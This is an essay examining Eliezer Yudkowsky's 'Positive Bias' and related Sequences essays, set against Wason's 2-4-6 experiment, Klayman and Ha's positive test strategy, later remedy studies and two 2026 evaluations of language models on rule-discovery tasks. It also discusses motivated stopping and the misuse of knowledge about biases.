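# Yudkowsky on Confirmation Bias: "Positive Bias: Look Into the Dark" and Related Essays

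## Wason's 2-4-6 experiment and what Yudkowsky concluded from it

Confirmation bias is the usual broad term for seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about it repeatedly in 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson about errors of judgement. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum on the same subject, and moved his essays there. Readers call the essays of 2006 to 2009 the Sequences because many of them build on one another in order. In one of the best known, *Positive Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky discusses a psychology experiment from 1960 and argues that people have given its result the wrong name.

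The essay opens with a puzzle. A teacher writes 2-4-6 on a blackboard and tells the class that the sequence obeys a rule about triplets of numbers. Students may write down any other triplets they like, and the teacher marks each one "Yes" if it fits the rule and "No" if it does not. A student who feels sure of the rule writes it down. One student had this record before guessing:

| Triplet | Answer |
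|---|---|
| 4-6-2 | No |
| 4-6-8 | Yes |
| 10-12-14 | Yes |

A reader who wants to try the puzzle should stop here, choose a rule, and decide whether to test another triplet first.

The rule is that the numbers must ascend. The student's results fit that rule, but they fit "numbers going up by two" and "numbers going up in equal steps" just as well. The "No" for 4-6-2 doesn't help, because that triplet breaks all three rules. Yudkowsky suggests trying 20-23-26, which someone who believes in steps of two would expect to fail, but which gets a "Yes". That result would still fit "equal steps", which the "Yes" for 1-2-9 would rule out too. A positive test is a test of a case that should fit the rule if one's hypothesis is right, and a negative test is a test of a case that should not. Yudkowsky uses "positive bias" to mean making positive tests and neglecting negative ones.

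### Wason's experiment

Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, devised the task. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes how he gave it to 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time. He told them that the rule concerned a relation between the three numbers, and asked them to write a reason beside every triplet they tried. He also told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, Wason said so, and the subject continued until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

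Wason chose the rule "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude" because it is broader than almost any rule that 2-4-6 suggests. Every triplet that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so a person who thinks the rule is "goes up by two" can keep inventing examples of it and hear "Yes" every time.

Six of the 29 participants got the rule right in their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The six had tested a mean of 8.0 triplets before that announcement, compared with 3.68 for the 22.

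Wason also measured how often subjects tried triplets that conflicted with their own reasons. He checked each reason a subject had written against the triplet beside it and every later triplet, then divided the number of incompatible triplets by the number of compatible ones. Someone who writes "even numbers" and keeps trying even numbers scores near zero, and later trying 1-17-23 would raise the score. The mean ratio was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 tried no incompatible triplets.

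One student, for example, a 19-year-old woman in her first year, tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. She heard "Yes" four times and announced that two is added each time to form the next number. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the mean of the other two. After trying 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, she announced that the difference between neighbouring numbers is the same, which is almost the same as her previous rule. She then tried 12-8-4, heard her only "No", and announced a fourth wrong rule, that the same number is always added. Finally, she tried 1-4-9 and gave the correct rule after 17 minutes.

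The ratio measures how far people moved away from their earlier ideas, which is slightly different from how often they set out to refute them. One of the six successful subjects tried 8-10-12 ("even numbers increasing in two's"), then 2-6-10 ("even numbers increasing in four's"), then 6-4-2 ("even numbers decreasing in two's"). Each triplet fits the reason she wrote next to it, so by her own notes she was making a positive test of a new idea each time. Yudkowsky writes that to find the rule "you would have to generate triplets that shouldn't fit". The subject's triplets didn't fit the idea she had just left, but that seems to have been a by-product of testing a new one.

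Wason also noted that a "No" may not eliminate a wrong hypothesis. Someone who thinks the numbers must increase by two and tries 6-4-2 hears "No", which is also what their hypothesis predicts. If a hypothesis is too narrow, only a "Yes" to a triplet it excludes can eliminate it.

### Yudkowsky's summary against the paper

Yudkowsky reports that the subjects typically expressed high confidence in their guesses, but that "only 21%" of them guessed the rule, and that replications have continued to show success rates of around 20%.

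The 21% is the six of 29 subjects who were right at their first announcement. Most of the others found the rule later, though a reader of the essay could easily suppose they never did. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the task for language models, puts the number who eventually found the rule at 21 of 29, or 72%. Thirteen subjects announced exactly one wrong rule. Ten of them were right at their next announcement, and the other three made no further announcement. Since this group leaves out anyone who went wrong twice, the fairer rate is ten of the 22 who started with a wrong rule. Being told once that they were wrong was enough to make many people search differently. Wason thought that the run of "Yes" answers had at first kept subjects from considering any other rule, and that announcing a wrong rule removed this block.

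Wason had told his subjects to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident, so their high confidence is partly an effect of the procedure. He also reports that they showed considerable surprise when told they were wrong, which is better evidence of their confidence.

Yudkowsky's students may test as many triplets as they like, but Wason asked his subjects to find the rule with the minimum number of triplets. Somebody who stopped after three or four was to some extent doing as asked. Wason also told his subjects that they had no time limit, though he ended sessions that passed 45 minutes. The difference in instructions probably matters less than it might seem, because the six who succeeded had the same instructions as the rest. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) also reports that only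 37% of 60 untrained people found the rule within three announcements, even though they were told to test as many triplets as they needed. More than half of Wason's subjects had found it within two.

The claim about replications holds for first announcements on the standard task. Branchini and colleagues give a success rate of about 20%, citing six papers, including Wason's own. Gale and Ball (2005) give the same figure in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*. The claim does not hold for altered versions of the task, some of which people solve most of the time.

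Wason came to think that the success rate distracted from his point. Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003), in the obituary *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, quote him as writing in 1968 that the aim was to see how people behaved once confirming evidence had corroborated their hypotheses. On that reading, the ratio of 0.24 is the finding, and the 21% success rate is a consequence of his choice of a broad rule.

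### A cold error with its own name

Yudkowsky's main conclusion is that the term "confirmation bias" conflates the habit of trying positive rather than negative examples with the effort to preserve a belief one started with. He would call the habit "positive bias" and keep "confirmation bias" for the effort to preserve a belief.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody comes to the 2-4-6 task caring whether numbers go up by two. The task is "cold", in his word, and people still make the mistake, so a wish to protect the belief cannot be the cause. If he is right, the separate name is useful in practice, because someone who looks for signs of attachment to a theory and finds none may still have tested it badly. Conversely, curing people of positive bias would do nothing about errors that involve a stake in the answer, such as motivated stopping, where someone ends a search because they like the current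 answer.

Wason's results up to the first announcement fit this well. His subjects had held their ideas for only a few minutes and had seen almost no evidence against them, so they had little to defend. A follow-up described by Evans and Johnson-Laird points the same way. Wason asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong, and most replied that they would keep producing examples of their hypothesis. This looks more like a mistaken idea of what a test is than a reluctance to run one.

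After the first announcement, the evidence is less clear. In more than half the cases, subjects who heard that their rule was wrong next tried a triplet that still fit it. Three subjects announced one rule repeatedly in different words, as the 19-year-old did with her equal differences, and three reworded their rule on the spot without trying another triplet. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which a failed spell must have been mispronounced. It at least closely resembles preserving one's original belief, and it appeared within minutes in a task with no stakes. Wason guessed that these subjects were unable to change the concept and changed its description instead. That would explain the rewording without a motive to protect the belief, but we can't tell from his records whether they were unable or unwilling.

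The experiment shows that people neglect negative tests even when they have no prior attachment to the idea they are testing, which is enough to justify two terms. It does not show that the two errors remain separate once a person has committed to an answer aloud.

### What a hypothesis rules out

Yudkowsky moves from number triplets to explanations in general. He writes that the strength of a hypothesis lies in what it cannot explain. If a theory could explain an event and its opposite equally well, seeing the event is no evidence for the theory. To check whether a theory has this flaw, one has to look for outcomes it could not explain, but someone with positive bias looks only at those it explains well.

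Yudkowsky's historical example is phlogiston, the substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies gave off. They said a flame in a closed box goes out because the air becomes saturated with phlogiston. Yudkowsky argues that they could just as easily have explained a flame that kept burning. In a companion essay, *Fake Causality*, he adds that the chemists fitted their explanation to results they had already seen, so the theory "could explain everything".

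This is doubtful as history. Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, calls it a basic misconception that phlogiston had no empirical footing, and describes detailed links between the theory and laboratory operations. He quotes Henry Cavendish, one of the ablest chemists of the period, who judged in 1784 that phlogiston explained the phenomena at least as well as Antoine Lavoisier's rival theory, which eventually won. Chang also grants that the version held by Richard Kirwan, a late defender of phlogiston, was eventually inconsistent with some experimental results. A theory that permitted every result could not have been inconsistent with any, so Yudkowsky's point needs a different example.

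His other example is "emergence", the idea that a whole can have properties its parts lack. Yudkowsky had criticised the word as an empty explanation, and a commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as examples of it. He replied that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were examples too. This reply works against anyone who says a metal superconducts because of emergence, since they could give the same explanation for a metal that doesn't. It has less force against someone who uses the word only to classify phenomena and explains each one some other way.

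This part of the argument is about probability and doesn't depend on Wason's data. Yudkowsky had made it in two earlier essays. In *Your Strength as a Rationalist* he recalls a chatroom where someone said that a friend had called an ambulance for chest pains and the paramedics had said it was nothing. The story puzzled Yudkowsky, who believed that ambulance crews always take such patients to hospital, but he explained the puzzle away by trusting the paramedics. It later emerged that the friend had made the story up. Yudkowsky concluded that if his model of the world could explain a false story so easily, he couldn't learn much from it about true ones.

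*Conservation of Expected Evidence* contains the mathematics. Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. Then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E)

The probability one gives H now must equal the average of the probabilities one would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise confidence in H, the other must lower it. No observation can be expected, on average, to strengthen a belief, so Yudkowsky says that one can seek to test a theory but never to confirm it.

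Suppose a subject in the 2-4-6 task considers only two rules, giving 80% to "going up by two" and 20% to "any ascending numbers". Both rules predict "Yes" for 8-10-12, so the answer is certain beforehand and the 80% cannot change. The rules predict different answers for 20-23-26. There is an 80% chance of a "No", which would raise the hypothesis to 100%, and a 20% chance of a "Yes", which would lower it to zero. The average is still 80%, as the formula requires, but the subject learns which rule is right. The positive test, 8-10-12, is uninformative here because the alternative is broader than the hypothesis. Against other alternatives, a positive test can be more informative, as a commenter on *Positive Bias* argued.

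### Whether the habit lies below words

Yudkowsky's last claim is that positive bias is "sub-verbal" and depends on which example comes to mind. He argues that people are not following a rule to think only of positive examples, so teaching them the opposite rule will not help. They have to learn "wordlessly", by retraining a reflex. From his own experience, he reports that he had read extensively on confirmation bias and still missed the catch when he first saw the 2-4-6 task. He also writes that people will agree with him and then, in their next sentence, unthinkingly do the opposite.

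The idea has precedents in Wason's work. He concluded from the reworded rules that insight into one's own thinking is often defective. According to Evans and Johnson-Laird, Wason and Evans proposed in 1975 that people's stated reasons may be rationalisations of unconscious biases, and distinguished fast, error-prone unconscious processes from slower, deliberate ones. Wason's 1960 experiment cannot show whether a warning works, because he never warned anyone, though other researchers did.

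Their early results mostly favour Yudkowsky. Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, acknowledge that telling people to falsify had not improved their performance in most previous attempts, but it did in their own experiment. Subjects told to disconfirm sought and obtained more falsifying information, and solved the task significantly more often, than subjects told to confirm or told neither. The Gormans attribute the difference from earlier work to not telling subjects whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, quote an instruction of this kind, which is close to the sentence Yudkowsky says cannot help: one can learn whether a hypothesis is correct by testing triplets that one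 does not think will fit the rule.

A later experiment separates two things that his claim joins, changing how people test their hypotheses and helping them find the rule. In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* (1987), Gorman and colleagues used a still broader rule, that the three numbers must be different. Subjects told to disconfirm tried more triplets that didn't fit their hypotheses, so the instruction did change what they tested. But they did not solve the task significantly more often, because they could not get the disconfirming answers they needed. Only a triplet with a repeated number gets a "No" under that rule, and the subjects had trouble knowing which of the countless possible negative tests to make.

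Gale and Ball's results fit that diagnosis. They used a version in which people look for two rules at once, one called Dax (ascending numbers) and one called Med (everything else). It is logically the same as Wason's task, but success rates above 60% are common. They gave 43 students 2-4-6 as an example of Dax, along with one example of Med. When the Med example was 6-4-2, 17 of 23 students found the ascending rule, compared with four of 20 when it was 4-4-4. Nobody solved it without trying at least one descending triplet. Solvers and non-solvers tried similar numbers of triplets that rose by unequal steps, even though those are the triplets that refute "equal steps". The unsuccessful students seem not to have considered that direction mattered, an idea that students could get from the single example 6-4-2 without retraining their reflexes.

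The most direct evidence against the claim is a 2025 experiment by Branchini and colleagues. They divided 180 people into three groups of 60. One group read and heard a short explanation, illustrated with shapes, of how to "think in opposites" by writing down a property of the example, writing down its opposite, and building the next test from the opposite. A second group learned only to list properties and build tests from those. The third had no training. Within three announcements, 78% of the opposites group found the rule, compared with 38% of the properties group and 37% of the untrained group. The opposites group also tested fewer triplets per announcement than the untrained group, and was already ahead on the first attempt. In all three groups, the task itself took less than 15 minutes on average.

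Words on a printed sheet, then, can double the success rate. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the sheet gave a procedure, with a column to fill in for each step, and that he had only denied that a general reminder to consider both kinds of example would work. The properties group's failure supports him, since it suggests that looking harder at the example does little by itself. He could add that the people given the procedure had it in front of them while they worked on an obvious puzzle. Branchini and colleagues did not study how the same people treated their own ideas when no one had told them they were being tested. Yudkowsky means his claim to cover that situation too, but his only evidence there is his own experience and his impressions of other people.

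## Whether testing positive examples is a mistake

Yudkowsky treats positive testing as a flaw that people should train themselves out of. Klayman and Ha made the main case against this view twenty years before his essay, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). Like Yudkowsky, they distinguish the habit Wason observed, which they call the "positive test strategy", from protecting a belief. But they think the strategy is usually a good way to find out that one is wrong, and that it fails in the 2-4-6 task because Wason chose a rule broader than almost anyone's guess.

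They point out that advice to "seek disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that should fail if one's guess is right, or those most likely to prove the guess wrong. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but often not in other tasks.

### Which tests can refute a guess

Let H be the set of cases that fit the guess and T the set that fit the true rule. A case in H but outside T refutes the guess, and only a positive test can find one. A case in T but outside H also refutes it, and only a negative test can find one of those. Whether such cases exist depends on how the two sets overlap. For someone whose guess is "goes up by two", the possibilities are:

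| True rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending numbers | Too narrow | None | 2-4-7 gets "Yes" |
| Three even numbers | Partly right (the sets overlap) | 1-3-5 gets "No" | 4-6-2 gets "Yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers, ascending | Too broad | 1-3-5 gets "No" | None |
| Descending numbers | Entirely wrong (the sets are disjoint) | 6-8-10 gets "No" | 9-5-1 gets "Yes" |
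| Goes up by two | Correct | None | None |

The "descending" row cannot occur in Wason's task, because subjects know from the start that 2-4-6 fits.

Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertising would work, the manufacturer will never discover the mistake by running more television commercials and has to try something else, such as magazine ads. If only prime-time commercials work, the manufacturer will learn nothing from magazine ads and more from television commercials at other hours. The manufacturer usually can't know in advance which situation this is.

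The two kinds of test can still differ in how likely they are to refute the guess. A positive test refutes it with probability P(not T | H), the share of cases fitting the guess that don't fit the rule. A negative test refutes it with probability P(T | not H), the share of cases not fitting the guess that do fit the rule.

Suppose H and T each cover 10% of all cases and share half of them. Then 5% of all cases are in H only and 5% are in T only, so there are as many refuting cases of one kind as of the other. But a positive test picks from the 10% of cases inside H, so it has a 50% chance of hitting one. A negative test picks from the 90% outside H, and its chance is 5 in 90, or about 5.6%. More generally, if H and T both cover a proportion p of all cases,

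P(not T | H) / P(T | not H) = (1 − p) / p

Positive tests are better whenever the rule covers less than half of cases. Klayman and Ha think most real questions are like this. For example, fewer than 1% of people have schizophrenia, so a researcher with a theory about who develops it will find errors faster by checking the people the theory picks out than by checking everyone else.

In Wason's task, a positive test can't refute the guess "goes up by two". A negative test using three different numbers picked at random has about a one in six chance of refuting it, because three numbers can be arranged in six orders and only one ascends. The other five orders get a "No", which doesn't refute the guess, as Wason said of 6-4-2. So even negative tests mostly fail here unless the subject chooses them well. The triplet 20-23-26 works because it ascends but not by twos, and someone who picks it for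 that reason has already partly thought of the true rule.

The formula assumes that H and T are about the same size. A set cannot lie wholly inside another of the same size unless the two are identical, so the assumption excludes Wason's case. Klayman and Ha defend it by saying that people rarely have much confidence in a guess that they believe covers far too many cases or far too few. That is reasonable for an epidemiologist, who knows roughly how many people are ill, but Wason's subjects had no such estimate for the triplets that fit the rule. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 triplets ascend and only 96 of them go up by two each time, so the most popular guess covered less than a thousandth of the triplets that fit the rule.

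Wason's task also leaves out half of the positive test strategy. As Klayman and Ha define it, the strategy includes checking whether cases already known to have the property fit the guess. For example, a psychiatrist can ask whether existing patients have the history that a theory predicts. This kind of test can expose a guess that is too narrow. It refutes the guess with probability P(not H | T), which is 50% in the example above, compared with 5.6% for a negative test. Wason's subjects began with one known case, 2-4-6, and built their guesses from it. A second example, picked at random from the ascending triplets up to 100, would have refuted even "equal steps" 98% of the time.

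Known cases are not always available. A university sees how the students it admits turn out, but not how those it rejected would have done. Klayman and Ha note that its admission criteria can become too restrictive for the same reason Wason's subjects went wrong. They don't claim that people weigh any of this before choosing a test. They think people fall back on positive testing when they lack specific information or have too much to keep in mind, and that the habit persists because it usually works. Yudkowsky could accept most of that, since he also thinks the habit is automatic, but he disagrees with them about how much harm it does.

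### The argument under the essay

A commenter on *Positive Bias* called Constant reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Suppose the true rule is c = a + b, and someone guesses c = a − b. The triplet 4, 6, −2 fits the guess and gets a "No", so a single positive test refutes the guess. The triplet 4, 6, 8 doesn't fit the guess and also gets a "No", so the person learns nothing from it. If subjects expected rules of this kind, Constant argued, their method was sound and only the expectation was wrong. They needed some such expectation, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers. An experimenter who knows what people tend to assume can always design a task in which those assumptions mislead them. Constant later described the comment as more speculative than definite.

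Robin Hanson objected to the experiment's design. He wrote that economists who run this kind of study give subjects some indication of how they will choose the hidden truth, and then choose it that way. Otherwise, he argued, an experimenter can always make people look like fools by showing them an example that is rare given their expectations. Wason's example was rare, since only about one in 1,700 ascending triplets up to 100 goes up by two. A subject who took 2-4-6 for a typical example had good reason to favour a narrow rule.

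Yudkowsky replied that nature doesn't meet the standards of an economics experiment either. Hanson answered that nature does include rare events, but that we should judge people's inferences on average across the kinds of cases they face.

In a longer comment, Yudkowsky allowed that the starting example might be unfair, but argued that this doesn't excuse what subjects did next. He is right that when people make up the triplets themselves, and all of them go up by two, the pattern is their own doing and is no evidence for a narrow rule. He also noticed that people readily make a guess more specific, such as "goes up by two and all positive", but seldom look for a more general one.

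His other argument was that "positive" and "negative" are symmetrical labels when someone questions an oracle, so a preference for positive tests can only be a quirk of human psychology. This doesn't follow. Swapping the labels doesn't change the logic, but the two sets usually differ in size, and positive tests are efficient because they search the smaller one. Klayman and Ha add that people tend to label the smaller set positive. If 80% of a population had some disease, for example, researchers would start asking who was immune.

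Whether testing positive examples is a mistake depends on how often people's guesses are too narrow outside the laboratory. Applying Hanson's standard would require a count, which neither he nor Yudkowsky offered. Klayman and Ha's figures show that the things people investigate are often rare, but a guess about something rare can still be too narrow. The answer probably varies by subject. Someone who generalises from a few similar examples will probably include features that the examples share by accident, and so guess too narrowly. But people who start from a sweeping theory are more likely to guess too broadly, and Yudkowsky's advice to look for negative examples would make things worse for them.

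Another commenter, Stuart, thought the advice addressed the wrong problem. He imagined the task with ten numbers instead of three. A random ordering of ten numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of ascending, so a person could try a hundred random negative tests, hear "No" every time, and become more confident of a wrong rule. Someone with two competing guesses could test an example of each, hear "Yes" to both, and know that neither was right. Stuart concluded that "I may be wrong, I should check" is a less useful thought than "there may be other explanations".

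### Giving people a second rule to find

Experiments on remedies give Stuart some support. Telling people to disconfirm their guesses worked for Gorman and Gorman but had failed in most earlier attempts. Tweney, Doherty and colleagues (1980) first tried instructions meant to change how subjects tested their ideas, but subjects clearly did better only when asked for two rules, Dax (ascending numbers) and Med (everything else). Gale and Ball later used the same method.

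According to Klayman and Ha, this greatly improved success, even though the subjects made fewer negative tests than usual. They treated Dax and Med as two separate ideas and tested each with examples that should fit it. Someone who tries 3-4-9 as an example of Med and is told "Dax" learns the same thing they would have learned from a negative test of "goes up by two", without looking for a failure.

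This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who says that people have to learn to "flinch toward the zero". The Dax and Med subjects still tested positive examples, and they succeeded because they had a second idea to test. Wason's subjects seem to have been short of ideas. In his records, 18 of the 22 whose first announcement was wrong announced a rule that included the reason they had written beside their first triplet.

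### Language models on the same task

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on versions of the task. Researchers can run a model through dozens of games with different rules and classify every test it makes, so these studies can separate some things that the human experiments could not. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the patterns are more interesting than the scores.

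Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven model configurations on 80 games each. They tested three models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each starting triplet fits four rules, and each rule is used in turn as the hidden one. The triplet 97-67-37, for example, fits "all prime", "contains a prime", "all positive" and "never increasing". A model that guesses "all positive" is too broad when the rule is "all prime", and a model that guesses "all prime" is too narrow when the rule is "contains a prime". This mix of rules is closer to what Hanson asked for than Wason's single broad rule, though the researchers describe their rules as generally broad. The models alternate between stating a guess and testing a triplet for 45 turns, and succeed if any of their guesses is right.

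Without added advice, success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning off to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Configurations that made more negative tests for each positive one tended to solve more games, as Yudkowsky would expect. But when reasoning was switched on, the largest Qwen3 model went from 33% to 41% while its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models also solved more games with a lower ratio when reasoning was on, so the gains from reasoning didn't come from making proportionally more negative tests.

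The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. One was a prompt version of "think in opposites", the method that Branchini and colleagues had taught to people. The other was the search for two rules, Dax and Med. Average success rates were:

| | No added advice | Think in opposites | Two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six configurations with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
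| Five configurations without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The reasoning models' gains were statistically significant. Without reasoning, the advice to think in opposites helped a little, and asking for two rules hurt somewhat. The largest Qwen3 model fell from 33% to 10%.

Jhaveri and colleagues also had models play 1,600 games with the "opposites" advice in the prompt, then trained models to imitate the resulting 72,000 tests without the advice. Models trained on their own tests from these games did about as well as they had with the advice. The smallest Qwen3 model, trained on tests by the largest, nearly tripled its success rate. Some of the improvement carried over to a different puzzle, where the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine, but there the training helped less than putting the advice in the prompt. The small model also became better at correcting itself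 in mathematics. Given five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% before the training. The large model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticise that study for not tracking whether each guess was too narrow or too broad. Their version recreates Wason's situation with words. The hidden rule might be "animals", while the three starting items all come from a smaller category, such as vertebrates. The player has 20 turns to test sets of three items and guess the rule. They chose this setting partly because accepted scientific theories sometimes turn out to be special cases of broader ones, as Newtonian mechanics is a limiting case of relativity. Such cases show that the problem is real, but they don't show that it is typical.

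Each of 12 models played 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% and its much smaller GPT-5-Nano won 12%. The best model without a separate reasoning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Models that relied more on positive tests won fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.78), and the relationship held after accounting for other differences between the models. Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 27% were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without a reasoning stage. These results fit Yudkowsky's diagnosis well, which is expected because the games were designed to make first guesses too narrow.

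Even here, testing was only part of the difficulty. The share of turns on which GPT-5.2-Chat's guess merely overlapped the true rule was 27 percentage points higher in games it lost than in games it won. In 92% of its lost games, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter, instead of what they referred to. More negative tests might have refuted these guesses sooner, but the model would still have had to produce a better one. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test any remedies.

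### What this means for verbal advice

Yudkowsky says that the problem "can't be solved just by knowing verbally" that one should think about both positive and negative examples. The prompt that Jhaveri and colleagues used ends with nearly the same advice, to "test triples that both confirm and contradict your current idea", and the reasoning models improved. But the prompt also contains the "opposites" procedure, and the researchers didn't test the advice without it, so their results can't show which part helped. Branchini and colleagues' experiment with people doesn't settle that question either.

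The training experiment is closer to what Yudkowsky recommends, since the models learned the habit from examples without being given a rule to follow. It shows that learning this way can work, at least for a language model with tens of thousands of examples. It doesn't show that practice is necessary, and on the unfamiliar puzzle the written advice worked better than the training.

Like Branchini and colleagues' subjects, the models that received advice could see it throughout, so neither study of models reproduces the lapse Yudkowsky complains of, in which someone who has heard days of lectures on positive bias still overlooks it in the moment. The models may also make human-looking mistakes for different reasons than people do. Bertolazzi and colleagues used words instead of numbers partly because the models' training data very probably included the 2-4-6 task, along with much other human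 reasoning. A model that tests only positive examples could be copying a habit from that text, which would tell us little about why people have it.

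## Biased searching and the misuse of knowledge about bias

Positive bias, as Yudkowsky defines it, can affect people who have no stake in the answer. Two of his other 2007 essays are about people who prefer a particular answer. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (October) discusses how they decide when to stop looking for evidence. *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (April) discusses how they argue against evidence they dislike, and whether studying psychology makes the problem worse.

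### Deciding when to stop

The October essay starts from a distinction that Yudkowsky credits to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People who like a conclusion ask whether the evidence allows them to believe it, and people who dislike it ask whether the evidence compels them to. Yudkowsky points out that in most experiments, people are given their evidence, while in ordinary life they have to find it. Someone buying a house looks at one, then another, revises what they are willing to pay, and at some point decides they have seen enough. Preferences can also bias the decision to stop looking. People may stop when they like the answer they have, which is motivated stopping, or keep searching when they dislike it, which is motivated continuation.

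Yudkowsky's example of continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might predispose people both to smoke and to get the disease. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms, and Yudkowsky suggests that this may have given him a hidden motive to call for more evidence. A commenter objected that only a correlation was known at the time. We can only guess at Fisher's motives, but Yudkowsky's argument against waiting doesn't depend on them. People had to decide whether to smoke in the meantime, and anyone who accepted the link provisionally could have changed their mind later.

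Yudkowsky offers two warning signs. The sign of motivated stopping is settling on a comfortable conclusion while plenty of evidence is still quick and easy to get, such as by visiting a website or thinking through a counterargument. The sign of motivated continuation is responding to unwelcome evidence by deciding to wait for more, when the additional evidence is expensive and won't arrive soon. Both signs rule out an excuse. For example, the effort of searching is a good reason to stop, but not when the next piece of evidence takes five minutes to find. The signs can also mislead, since the easily gathered evidence may be worthless and an expensive study may be the only informative one.

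Motivated stopping and continuation share a motive with confirmation bias, and Yudkowsky himself counts continuation as a form of motivated skepticism. But a person can choose sources fairly, read each one fairly, and still quit as soon as the balance favours them. Reading both sides would not prevent this, but deciding beforehand how much to read would. The idea also covers choices with no belief to confirm, such as which house to buy. Whether the habit does much harm is less clear than the essay suggests.

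### What stopping early does to a belief

Suppose a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each test of it gives the right answer two times in three. A favourable result doubles the odds that the claim is true, and an unfavourable one halves them. The budget covers at most three tests. One person always runs all three. Another wants the claim to be true and stops as soon as their belief in it reaches 2/3.

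The first test is favourable half the time, and the second person then stops at once. Otherwise their belief falls to 1/3, and only two favourable results in a row can lift it to 2/3. That full sequence has a probability of 1/9, so they end at 2/3 with probability 1/2 + 1/9 = 11/18, or 61%. They end at 1/3 with probability 4/18 and at 1/9 with probability 3/18. Their average final belief is

11/18 × 2/3 + 4/18 × 1/3 + 3/18 × 1/9 = 1/2

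This is the 50% they started with, as *Conservation of Expected Evidence* says it must be. Each final belief is also correct given the results the person has seen. They reach 2/3 more often than someone who runs every test, but they can never reach 8/9, which three favourable results would justify.

| | Always three tests | Stop at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests | 3 | 2 |
| Ends at 2/3 or higher | 50% | 61% |
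| The same, if the claim is true | 74% | 81% |
| The same, if the claim is false | 26% | 41% |
| The side they favour is the right one | 74% | 70% |

So the stopper has decided on less evidence, but has not fooled themselves. They back the wrong side 30% of the time instead of 26%, and save one test on average. That is a sensible trade if the decision is minor and tests take a lot of time or money, but not if they take almost none, which is why Yudkowsky's first warning sign mentions cheap evidence.

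Other people can be misled more easily. Suppose the stopper reports only that the tests favoured the claim, and listeners assume there were three tests. They will give the claim a probability of 74%, when it should be 67%. A commenter on the essay gave the historical example of Lazzarini, who estimated pi by dropping needles on a ruled surface and counting how many crossed a line. His estimate was right to six decimal places. The commenter thinks Lazzarini worked in batches of a size that could produce the fraction 355/113, and stopped when one did. A reader who saw only the final count would think the method far more precise than it is. People can also mislead themselves this way if, years later, they remember only that they looked into a question and found in favour of the claim.

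Another commenter wrote that in tests of psychic powers, experimenters can get any result they want by choosing when to stop. This is a problem for conventional significance tests, which usually assume that the number of trials was fixed in advance. It does not apply to someone who updates as in the example. Even with unlimited tests, a false claim would reach a probability of 2/3 only half the time, and 97% only one time in 32.

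The example assumes that people weigh each result correctly and don't choose tests for the answers they will give. In a 2025 paper on political reasoning, Little and Nunnari similarly argue that selective attention and memory need not bias people's beliefs if they allow for the selection, but that people mostly don't. Motivated stopping probably causes most of its harm when combined with these other habits.

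### Knowledge as ammunition

The April essay opens with Yudkowsky telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she must apply this evenly, including to herself. She replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!" A second person learned the same fact, announced that you can't trust experts, and then made his own elaborate, error-prone forecast. Yudkowsky also told a man about people who use their intelligence to argue away whatever they dislike. The next time Yudkowsky said something unwelcome, the man accused him of being such a "sophisticated arguer" without pointing to any flaw in what he had said.

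Yudkowsky calls this a fully general counterargument, meaning an objection that one can raise against any conclusion, whether or not it is true. The fact about experts is not quite that, because people can use it to judge how far to discount them. But it misleads people who discount only some experts. Suppose two independent experts disagree about a claim that starts at 50%, and each is 99% confident. Someone who takes both at their word stays at 50%, and so does someone who marks both down to 70%. But someone who marks down only the expert they dislike multiplies odds of 99 to 1 by odds of 3 to 7 and ends up 98% sure that the other expert is right. If they had known nothing about overconfidence, they would have stayed at 50%, which is the right answer.

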